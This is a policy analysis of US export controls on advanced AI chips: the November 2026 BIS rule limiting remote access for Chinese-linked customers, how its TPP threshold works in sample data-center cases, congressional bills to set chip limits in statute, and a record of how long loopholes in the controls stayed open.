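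On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the EAR until November 19, 2026. An exporter checking the EAR in March 2026 would still have found that sending 5,000 H100s to Switzerland generally required a license, because the order was too large for the small-order exception. To ship without a license, the exporter had to rely on the announcement, which had not amended the regulation.

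Most exporters could probably accept that for a simple sale to a Swiss company. The harder cases involved parts of the rule that did something other than restrict exports. Morrison Foerster writes that companies lacked clarity about provisions that had codified or reinforced older BIS guidance. The rule had also created the Advanced Compute Manufacturing license exception, which BIS eventually kept. In the meantime, a company that used the exception was relying on a rule that BIS had rejected. The same announcement caused the doubts about Chinese subsidiaries abroad and the foundry presumption.

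BIS withdrew a first draft of the replacement in March 2026. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a cut-down version that officials might share with industry as soon as September. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing it. BIS never published a proposal, but the press coverage gave anyone planning to rent chips to Chinese customers about three months' warning.

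### Why renting was not an export

BIS answers companies' questions about the EAR in advisory opinions. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS also did not consider it an export when a company hosted a program on a US server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

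On this reading, an export requires something to move, and a rented chip stays in its rack while the customer sends in data and gets back results. The reading was sensible in 2009, when few people thought of rented computing as a way to get strategic technology. It also made Commerce's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models legally awkward.

Once BIS restricted chips, the opinions left a large gap. Tencent could not have H100s shipped to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but it could rent any number of them from a Malaysian company. If it trained a model there and downloaded the weights to Shenzhen, the chips would still not have left Malaysia. BIS had known about the problem since at least October 2023 but took three more years to act.

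### How the November 2026 rule reaches rentals

BIS used an older technique, an end-use control, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. An end-use control requires a license to ship an item if the shipper knows it is meant for a particular use. Here, the use is a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power, defined as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country ("restricted companies"). Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old opinions but does not entirely overturn them.

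The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the control in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It applies to data centers in any foreign country, including close allies. BIS reviews applications case by case. The control covers the chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090 that contain them, and the related ".z" products, but not separate high-bandwidth memory.

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a chip seller cannot use not asking as an excuse. BIS expects sellers and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from a D:5 country or Macau. Renting through a reseller does not avoid the limit, which includes computing power that reaches a restricted company indirectly. A server manufacturer also cannot rely on the EAR's *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts a foreign product with only a small share of controlled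 American parts.

The control also applies after the chips arrive. Under the EAR, a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country can count as an in-country transfer. If a data center bought its chips to serve local hospitals and later begins renting them to Alibaba above the limit, that change needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase.

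A total of 757 H100 or H200 chips comes to 11,984,824 TPP, and one more would exceed the limit. A restricted company needs a license to buy even one H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, though the two are still treated very differently.

BIS says it wants to undermine restricted companies' ability to train advanced models. At 40 percent of peak speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit rules out the largest training runs, but it is less of an obstacle to smaller ones. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for all of V3's training, which 757 chips could supply in 153 days if each did as much work as one of DeepSeek's H800s.

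### A data center near the limit

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor with 2,000 H200s. A Chinese carmaker rents 500 of them, and the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese game studio rents 250. The rest serve Malaysian and Japanese customers. The restricted companies' share is

(500 + 250) × 15,832 = 11,874,000,

which is 1 percent below the limit. The carmaker then asks for one more server, with eight chips:

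758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656.

The operator is now 656 points over and needs a license, although no chip has moved.

This calculation assumes that the limit applies to the combined computing power of the operator's restricted customers. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, the carmaker could rent another 257 chips before anyone needed a license.

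It also assumes that the operator can identify which chips each customer uses. Cloud companies often pool their chips and send each job to whichever ones are free. If the carmaker's jobs can run on any of the 2,000 chips, BIS might count all of them, for a total of 31.7 million. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

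BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Johor operator had a second site with 100 H200s for the same carmaker, each site would be under the limit on its own, but linking them would put the total well over it.

That distinction makes sense for training, where chips have to exchange results constantly. It makes much less sense for running finished models, because each site can serve its own users without exchanging data with the others. A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centers would have 7,570 chips, which do not appear to be counted together under the definition of linked data centers.

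TPP also measures speed, not how long the customer uses the chips. A customer can rent 757 H100s for a full year without exceeding the limit and get 6.6 million chip-hours, more than twice what V3 took. Renting 800 for an afternoon exceeds the limit, even though it provides only a few thousand chip-hours.

The control's design seems to leave two other gaps. First, the H20 falls just outside 3A090, so a foreign data center of any size that contained only H20s would apparently not need a license under this section. Such a data center would still be good at running models, which BIS says it also wants to prevent at this scale. Second, the control applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it appears to leave data centers in the United States free to rent to restricted companies.

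### The same limit with better chips

A limit in TPP stays constant in computing power, which means that it covers fewer chips as each one gets faster.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within 12,000,000 TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 SXM or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Hypothetical chip twice as fast as the B200 | 72,000 | 166 |

If the Johor operator replaced its H200s with B200s one for one, the two restricted customers' 750 chips would total 27 million TPP, more than twice the limit. At eight chips per server, the operator could stay within the limit by offering such customers at most 41 B200 servers, compared with 94 H200 servers.

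Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the limit. If a certain amount of computing power is dangerous, it is equally dangerous in 757 chips or 166, and a limit on the number of chips would loosen with every new generation. But ordinary business use grows too. In a few years, a Chinese retailer with a couple of dozen servers abroad could exceed a limit that BIS set with large training clusters in mind. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same TPP, so the limit may become looser for an AI laboratory even as it becomes stricter for the retailer. The 2025 quotas were due to end in 2027, which would have forced BIS to review them.

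### Recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online store displays or the videos in a social media feed. It said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters a lot because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, run huge recommender systems for customers outside China.

The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the same H200s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. An operator usually can't read its customers' programs, and doing so would often breach its contract. It may be able to tell a training run from a recommender by the pattern of network traffic or power use, though recommenders need training too. When BIS exempted gaming cards in 2023, it could at least look at how the manufacturer marketed them.

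### Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers

A data center that was providing restricted companies with more than the limit before November 19 has 90 days to get a license to continue. That period ends on February 17, 2027, four weeks after the deadline for public comments. If BIS changes the threshold in response to the comments, some operators will already have applied for licenses they don't need or dropped customers they could have kept.

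Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", an unusual penalty. BIS normally fines companies for acting without a required license, but continuing an existing rental may not involve any export, reexport or transfer for BIS to penalize. The threat still works because a data center that cannot buy new chips will soon lose its customers to one that can.

In the rule, BIS also made assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that had served restricted companies remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The operators have a strong reply, because BIS said in public advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. Wiley describes the law before November 2026 in the same way. BIS would have a better case against a company that existed only to hold chips for one Chinese customer, because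 it could argue that the customer was the real recipient and that the seller had therefore needed a license under the headquarters requirement. But it would be unfair to punish an ordinary cloud company with many customers for following BIS's advice.

### Licenses for five more countries

BIS repealed the worldwide license requirement and restored the shorter list of countries that had needed licenses before the AI Diffusion Rule. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

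This requirement is separate from the 12,000,000 limit and depends on where the chips are going. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips for a data center serving only Malaysian hospitals now needs a license even for the first chip. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license if the exporter reports the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exclusion does not cover companies from allied countries, so a Japanese cloud provider in Singapore is treated like a local one.

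American cloud companies gain an advantage because they can fill a data center in Johor with chips while a local competitor waits for BIS approval. They remain subject to the data-center limit, however, and would need a license to rent 800 H200s there to Tencent. BIS presumably trusts American companies more because it can inspect their records and punish their executives in the United States.

BIS also warned governments that Commerce would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period.

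The new requirement affects far fewer countries than the 2025 quotas and sets no ceiling on what each may receive. It does not apply to Poland or Switzerland. The comparison is less clear for Malaysia, because the old rule would have allowed small orders without a license, and the country would have known in advance roughly how much it could expect.

### The first reactions

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as an important step. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This is true of Blackwell chips, but three days later another House committee released records showing that Commerce had approved the sale of almost 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese companies.

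People who follow BIS were surprised when it admitted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

In Southeast Asia, the worry was about investment. Singapore said it was studying the details, and *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) said the crackdown could end the region's data center boom. Before BIS released the text, Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that he expected the crackdown to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centers. He expected Malaysia to be hit hardest, with effects in Thailand and Indonesia as well, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (박지은, 2026), a report by the Korean outlet iNews24. Malaysia had said on November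 12 that it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of powerful chips.

Commenters have not yet settled on an alternative to the 12,000,000 figure. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment mainly on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The Johor example suggests why, since a small change in how BIS counts shared chips or separate customers could affect an operator more than a change in the number.

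The rule's effect on China's total computing power depends on enforcement. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies. Rhodium estimates that the American lead in 2027 will be twelvefold instead of sixfold if Washington strictly enforces the limits on remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers, Rhodium expects the lead to peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to fivefold or threefold by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make itself.

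The first estimate combines three policies, so it does not show how much the remote-access limit would achieve alone. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation. Under case-by-case review, BIS could refuse nearly every application to serve a Chinese customer or approve most of them without changing the limit.

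## Attempts by Congress to set or veto the thresholds

Congress has written a computing limit into export control law once before, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998. The act set a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, an older measure of computer speed) and required the President to report to Congress and wait before raising it. Presidents raised it 95-fold in two and a half years. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were close to trying again with a bill that would put TPP limits into ECRA and stop BIS from loosening them for at least 18 months.

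### The 1998 threshold

Congress was reacting to the Clinton administration's decision in 1996 to relax export controls on computers. Companies could sell fairly fast machines without a license to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, and the administration left it to the companies to judge which buyers were civilian. An American manufacturer then sold machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

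Under the new law, an exporter had to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries. If any of the export control agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The President could raise the threshold, but the change took effect only 180 days after Congress received a report justifying it. The report had to cover the foreign availability of such computers, their military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

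| Announcement | New threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The GAO concluded that the justifications for the 1999 and 2002 increases did not fully address the subjects Congress had listed, but both increases went ahead. The law required the President to send a report but gave nobody the power to reject a poor one, so the waiting period began even if the justification was weak.

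In December 2000 the GAO also criticized the performance measure, because a buyer could link many computers below the threshold into a cluster as powerful as one computer far above it. Entry 3A090 has the same weakness, because buyers can link chips that fall below its thresholds.

By 2001 the notice threshold equaled the license threshold, so any computer that required notice already needed a license. In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a newer measure, weighted teraflops, and changed the limit from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 weighted teraflops.

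### The current bills and where they stand

Each current bill would change a different part of the power that Congress delegated in 2018. If any of them becomes law, it will most likely be through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, an annual law on military policy that Congress nearly always passes.

| Bill | Main change | Status on December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Puts chip limits in statute and gives Congress time to review licenses | Leaders have agreed to attach it to the defense act |
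| SAFE Chips Act | Freezes exports at the level China could buy in late 2025, for 30 months | Pending since December 2025, outside the agreed package |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives US buyers priority | Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the fiscal 2026 defense act |
| Chip Security Act | Requires companies to track exported chips | Leaders have agreed to attach it to the defense act |
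| Remote Access Security Act | Extends ECRA to rented computing power | House passed it in January 2026; the package has separate language on the subject |
| Defense authorization act, fiscal 2027 | Carries the other measures | Negotiators have not released the final text |

None of these is law yet. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense act, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and that its text could appear within days (cited in Faisal, *US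 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

The third bill in the package, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with US controls, and would require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

A bill announced as "in" the defense act may still be left out of the final law. In July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, announced that the bill had been included. But Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* shows that it was in the manager's amendment, a bundle of changes that the Senate had not yet adopted. The GAIN AI Act got further the year before and was still dropped in the final negotiations.

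### Writing the limits into statute

The AI OVERWATCH Act exists in several versions. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) ten days after President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks introduced in April with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, is tougher on the fastest chips. It divides data-center chips into "covered" chips, which BIS may license, and "restricted" chips, for which BIS must refuse every license to China and other countries of concern.

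| Test | Covered | Restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPP alone | At least 4,800 | At least 21,000 |
| TPP with performance density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 |
| Bandwidth | Memory 1,400 GB/s, interconnect 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s together | None |

Most of the bill's numbers come from BIS. Its covered group follows 3A090, and its 21,000 figure is the limit in the January 2026 rule. The bandwidth test would cover the H20, whose memory bandwidth is almost three times the bill's threshold. BIS restricted that chip through a private letter, so the bill would replace an unpublished test with a public one.

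A further clause restricts any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, if it meets one of the TPP or density tests in the "covered" column. BIS could therefore license an H200, with a TPP of 15,832, but would have to refuse a license for a new chip half as fast. NVIDIA designed the A800 and the H20 for China to fit under earlier thresholds, and this clause would prevent it from doing the same with a new chip at a TPP of 20,900. It could still design one just below 2,400 and ask for a license.

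Under the Senate bill, BIS could not change these numbers until 24 months after Commerce sent Congress a national AI strategy. Before any change, it would also have to find that the change would not harm national security, consult two committees 30 days ahead, update the strategy and win a majority vote of an interagency committee. The House bill requires an 18-month wait and the vote. A majority vote would let the State, Defense and Energy departments overrule Commerce, but their heads all answer to the President, so the vote is a weak check on a President who wants the limit raised.

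The freeze would also mainly stop BIS from loosening the controls, leaving it nearly as free as before to tighten them quickly. The covered group includes whatever BIS classifies under 3A090, so if BIS lowered the limits in that entry, the statute would appear to cover the added chips at once. If BIS raised the limits, the numbers in the statute would still apply. BIS could keep refusing licenses for any covered chip.

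The SAFE Chips Act, which Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* groups with the AI OVERWATCH Act, has a simpler design. It would require Commerce to deny licenses for chips better than those China could already get when senators introduced the bill, a few days before the H200 decision. It would therefore have blocked the H200, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act would leave that decision in place and set its threshold above the chip.

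### Reviewing and blocking licenses

ECRA now requires notice to Congress of amendments to the EAR, but not of individual licenses. The House bill would make Commerce send two committees a copy of each application for a covered chip at least 30 days before approving it. If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within that time, BIS could not issue the license. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports this process on the grounds that Congress has used it for arms sales since 1976.

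Judging by the record of arms sales, a congressional veto would be unlikely to work. A President will rarely sign a joint resolution against a sale that his own administration has proposed, so Congress would usually have to override his veto. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The 30-day limit makes success even less likely. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a resolution, so Congress would have to pass one in less than three weeks to leave any time for an override.

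The Senate bill of April requires the 30-day wait but does not mention a joint resolution. Mast restored the resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the defense bill, but left out the House bill's fast-track procedure, which was modeled on the one for arms sales. Without that procedure, opponents in the Senate could delay a resolution until the 30 days ran out. According to Faisal, the final package would give Congress a 30-day window to block licenses.

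The certifications Commerce must make could matter more than the vote. Under the Senate bill, Commerce must state that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports China's military capabilities, even indirectly. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so it is hard to see how an official could sign that statement for either. Commerce must also certify that the license will not harm the US lead in installed computing power. Read strictly, this requirement excludes any sizable sale, since every chip sent to China narrows the lead a little.

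The version in the July manager's amendment seems milder. Banks's office lists certifications about US supply, foundry capacity, existing controls on users and unauthorized remote access, most of which resemble conditions BIS already set in January.

Both original bills would also cancel every existing license to export covered chips to countries of concern. These include the approvals for almost 880,000 chips, most of which NVIDIA and AMD have not shipped. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after Commerce delivered the strategy. Neither bill sets a deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could end the pause within weeks by quickly writing a short document.

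### US buyers first, tracking and remote access

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* lists Microsoft among the bill's supporters and NVIDIA and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its opponents. The division follows commercial interest, since Microsoft buys these chips in huge numbers, NVIDIA sells them, and the association represents sellers.

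Banks's office says that the January 2026 rule adopted the bill's core principles. BIS required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, but it can drop that condition at any time. The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would go further by requiring Commerce to certify that supplies of the chips' main components, including high-bandwidth memory, could meet "the entirety of the demand" from US buyers. During a shortage, nobody could honestly certify that, so the requirement would amount to a ban. The Senate bill would require only that a license not harm availability.

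Performance limits cannot solve smuggling, because smugglers do not apply for licenses. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Faisal reports that NVIDIA announced a similar step days before the December hearing, saying it will require cloud customers outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for government audits. A legal requirement would also cover NVIDIA's competitors, and NVIDIA could not withdraw it once attention faded.

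Tracking shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. A server in Johor that Tencent rents from a Malaysian company would report the correct location. The Remote Access Security Act addresses such rentals by adding remote access to the activities the government can control under ECRA. Direct authority over access would also let BIS restrict rentals from data centers in the United States, which its November 2026 rule appears not to restrict. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for orders like the one on Anthropic's models.

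The defense package includes language on Chinese companies' remote access that Senator Dave McCormick supports. This language might expand the authority Congress has delegated to BIS by letting it regulate such access, while the package's limits on chip licenses would take a decision away from BIS.

### What the sponsors, NVIDIA and the administration want

Banks presents his bill as support for the President, saying that it will "reinforce President Trump's policy". The administration does not allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the bill would affect them only if the President changed his mind, as he did on the H20 within three months. Warren, who supports the whole package, is openly hostile to the administration's record. In her opening statement at the December 3 hearing, she asked why the government had let NVIDIA put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia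 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

NVIDIA's position has changed. Faisal reports that it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in 2025 with White House backing. In September 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that NVIDIA and AMD were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defense bill. At the hearing, Banks told Jensen Huang that NVIDIA had spent $5 million fighting his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

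NVIDIA's situation helps explain the change. The company has already stopped shipping H200s to China, so a ban costs it less than it would have a year ago. It is also in trouble over smuggling. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, and CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that he planned to deny knowingly selling to companies that diverted them.

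The administration has been quieter than in 2025. As of July, it had not taken a public position on the three bills, according to a press item on Senator Jim Banks's website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The same item said that the manager's amendment cut the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. Outside the government, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for keeping chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry.

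### Testing the 21,000 limit on the B200

NVIDIA's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, which is 71 percent above the Senate bill's limit for restricted chips. Under current law, BIS could make the chip available to Chinese buyers in a day. It could issue a final rule, as it did to ease review for the H200, and raise the limit from 21,000 to 40,000. It could also approve a license application despite the presumption of denial, without changing the rule. No exporter, competitor or member of Congress could easily stop either action in court.

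The Senate bill would require BIS to refuse the license. "Shall deny" is the kind of clear and mandatory command that the D.C. Circuit looks for in an ultra vires case, though it is uncertain who would have standing to sue over a license that BIS should not have granted. The administration also could not easily announce that it would ignore the requirement, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule, because an exporter that relied on that promise would be breaking a statute, and a later administration could prosecute. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the President should be able to use access to Blackwell chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks.

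The usual objection to putting a numerical threshold in a statute is that it becomes outdated. The MTOPS limit became outdated very quickly. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as so fast that the government classed it as a weapon. The current bills are less likely to restrict desktop computers because they exclude chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

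Thresholds set by Congress would still become outdated as chips improve. The total processing performance (TPP) of NVIDIA's leading chip rose from 4,992 in 2020 to 36,000 in 2024, a factor of 7.2. If it grows by the same factor over the following four years, the leading chip of 2028 will have a TPP of about 260,000. The B200 will have 14 percent of that, much as the H20 had 15 percent of the H100's TPP. Refusing to sell a B200 in 2028 would then be about as strict as refusing to sell an H20 was when the H100 led the market.

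Whether that is too strict depends mostly on what China can make by then. Huawei said in September 2025 that it planned to release a chip in late 2028 that would perform 4 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 32,000. If Huawei can produce such chips in large numbers, a ban on the B200 mainly protects Huawei's sales, but if it produces only a few, the ban still limits China's total computing power.

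If the bill were enacted in December 2026 and the strategy followed three months later, the 24-month freeze would end in March 2029, and an 18-month freeze in September 2028. The number might start to look outdated around those dates, so the objection has little force against a temporary freeze. It is stronger against what follows the freeze, because in the April text the duty to refuse restricted chips never expires and BIS would have to go through the full procedure to raise the limit.

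The risk of locking in mistakes is a stronger argument against the Senate bill than the risk that its formula will become outdated. The bill freezes the method for calculating TPP as it stood on January 1, 2026. BIS replaced its ambiguous first processing score after a year and corrected its definition of advanced memory in six weeks. Under the bill, BIS could still add chips that the formula missed, but if the formula wrongly restricted a harmless product, the seller would have to wait for the freeze to end or for Congress to amend the law.

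## What the record shows about speed and loopholes

The main argument for leaving the thresholds to BIS instead of Congress is that BIS can respond faster. Five gaps in the controls offer a rough test of this argument, because we can date both when outsiders could first see each gap and when BIS acted. The median delay was just over a year, and most of it had little to do with rulemaking procedure.

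### How long each gap stayed open

The delay in this table runs from the first public document that revealed the gap to the date of the BIS measure that covered it.

| Gap | Publicly visible | Used | BIS acted | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer rate | October 7, 2022 (text of the rule) | Late 2022 (A800) | October 25, 2023 (new limits) | 383 days |
| Memory bandwidth | October 25, 2023 (text of the rule) | 2024 (H20) | April 9, 2025 (letter to NVIDIA) | 532 days |
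| Foundry orders | October 22, 2024 (news report) | Before October 2024 (Huawei) | January 16, 2025 (foundry rule) | 86 days |
| Foreign subsidiaries | May 13, 2025 (BIS announcement) | Reportedly from mid-2025 | May 31, 2026 (guidance) | 383 days |
| Remote access | October 25, 2023 (BIS's reply to a comment) | By 2025 (Megaspeed, reportedly) | November 19, 2026 (remote-access rule) | 1,121 days |

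The foundry date comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, which cites a Reuters story from that day about TSMC alerting the US government. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had Alibaba as a customer and rented it NVIDIA servers that Megaspeed had installed in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

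The delays could reasonably be counted from other dates, and some of those change the result a lot. BIS had left memory speed out of its limits since October 2022, and counting from then would make the memory delay 30 months. It had warned foundries about suspicious orders in October 2023, 15 months before the foundry rule. The doubt about subsidiaries became a public controversy only days before BIS settled it. But remote access is the slowest case on any reasonable count. The comment that raised it was due by January 31, 2023, almost four years before the rule.

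Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cites press reports from October 2023 that BIS was expected to update the controls at least once a year. BIS has issued many rules since then but has not changed the 2023 TPP and density limits in 3A090.

A count of days also doesn't show how much passed through each gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the letter of April 2025, and puts their combined arithmetic speed at that of about 220,000 H100s. Since an H20 has 15 percent of an H100's TPP, that means roughly 1.5 million chips. Their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.75 million H100s, so the same imports look eight times as large when measured by bandwidth, which was the H20's strength.

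### Where the time went

Two of the five measures probably would not have needed notice and comment even if an ordinary agency had issued them. The H20 letter went to a single company, and the second measure was guidance on existing rules, which the APA generally lets agencies issue without a proposal. The exemption in ECRA could therefore have saved time on only the other three.

If the ordinary procedure had added nine months to each of those three, the transfer-rate gap would have stayed open for 22 months instead of 13, and the remote-access gap for about 25% longer. The foundry rule would have taken a year instead of 86 days. The real difference may be smaller, because an ordinary agency can sometimes claim good cause and skip the proposal too.

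The foundry rule best shows what the exemption can do. BIS published it four days before a change of administration, so a comment period would have left the decision to officials who soon abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was also politically easy, because TSMC had itself reported the problem and few people in Washington wanted to defend supplying chips to Huawei.

For the transfer rate, almost nine months passed between the comment deadline and the new limits, and BIS spent part of that time working out TPP. An exemption does not remove the need to find a better formula, and the work on TPP improved the result.

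The delay in restricting the H20 was mostly a choice. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory sold separately but deliberately left out memory attached to processors. BIS already had the technical understanding and a rule on high-bandwidth memory, but it took another four months to restrict the H20. Three months after that, the administration promised licenses during a trade truce with China. The exemption lets BIS act quickly once officials make a decision, but it doesn't help them reach one or stick to it.

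The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the doubt about subsidiaries by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Government Accountability Office issued a decision on that announcement on May 12, 2026, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded from it that the rule remained legally in effect. BIS settled the narrower question about subsidiaries 19 days after the decision, in a single page. The year's delay came from a change of policy and, reportedly, from disagreement among officials about whether a gap existed.

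The 1,121 days for remote access divide into three periods:

- 448 days from BIS's reply to the commenter until it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted some rentals
- 118 days until BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule
- 555 days until the replacement took effect

Half of the delay therefore came after BIS abandoned its existing rule. The White House had decided to undo the previous administration's chip controls, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, and a first replacement failed to get through review in March 2026. Doubts about whether ECRA covers rentals may have added to the delay.

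The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the replacement on November 15, and it took effect four days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal surrounding NVIDIA's chief executive. If that is right, political embarrassment did more to end the delay than anything in the rulemaking process.

### Four causes of loopholes

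| Cause | Examples | What would fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule measures the wrong quantity | Link speed (A800, H800); no limit on memory speed (H20) | A different formula |
| Companies can fit products to the line | H20, 32 points below a TPP limit; dies just under 30 billion transistors | A lower limit, or a smaller difference in treatment on either side of it |
| The rule leaves out a transaction | Foreign subsidiaries; rented computing power; memory sold inside a processor | A wider license requirement |
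| Enforcement is weak | Orders by front companies; smuggling | Inspections, staff and penalties |

Some gaps have two causes. The H20 escaped the limits because BIS did not measure memory speed and because NVIDIA could calculate exactly how much arithmetic speed to give up. In the case of the foundry gap, US rules already barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei, and SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* blames weak checks on end customers. BIS then tried to improve enforcement with a new threshold on transistor count, but a front company can stay below it.

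BIS rewrote the limits in 3A090 to close only one of the five gaps, the one in the transfer rate. For the others it used a letter, a presumption for foundries, a page of guidance and a new end-use control. The ability to change a chip's performance limit overnight therefore matters less than it first appears.

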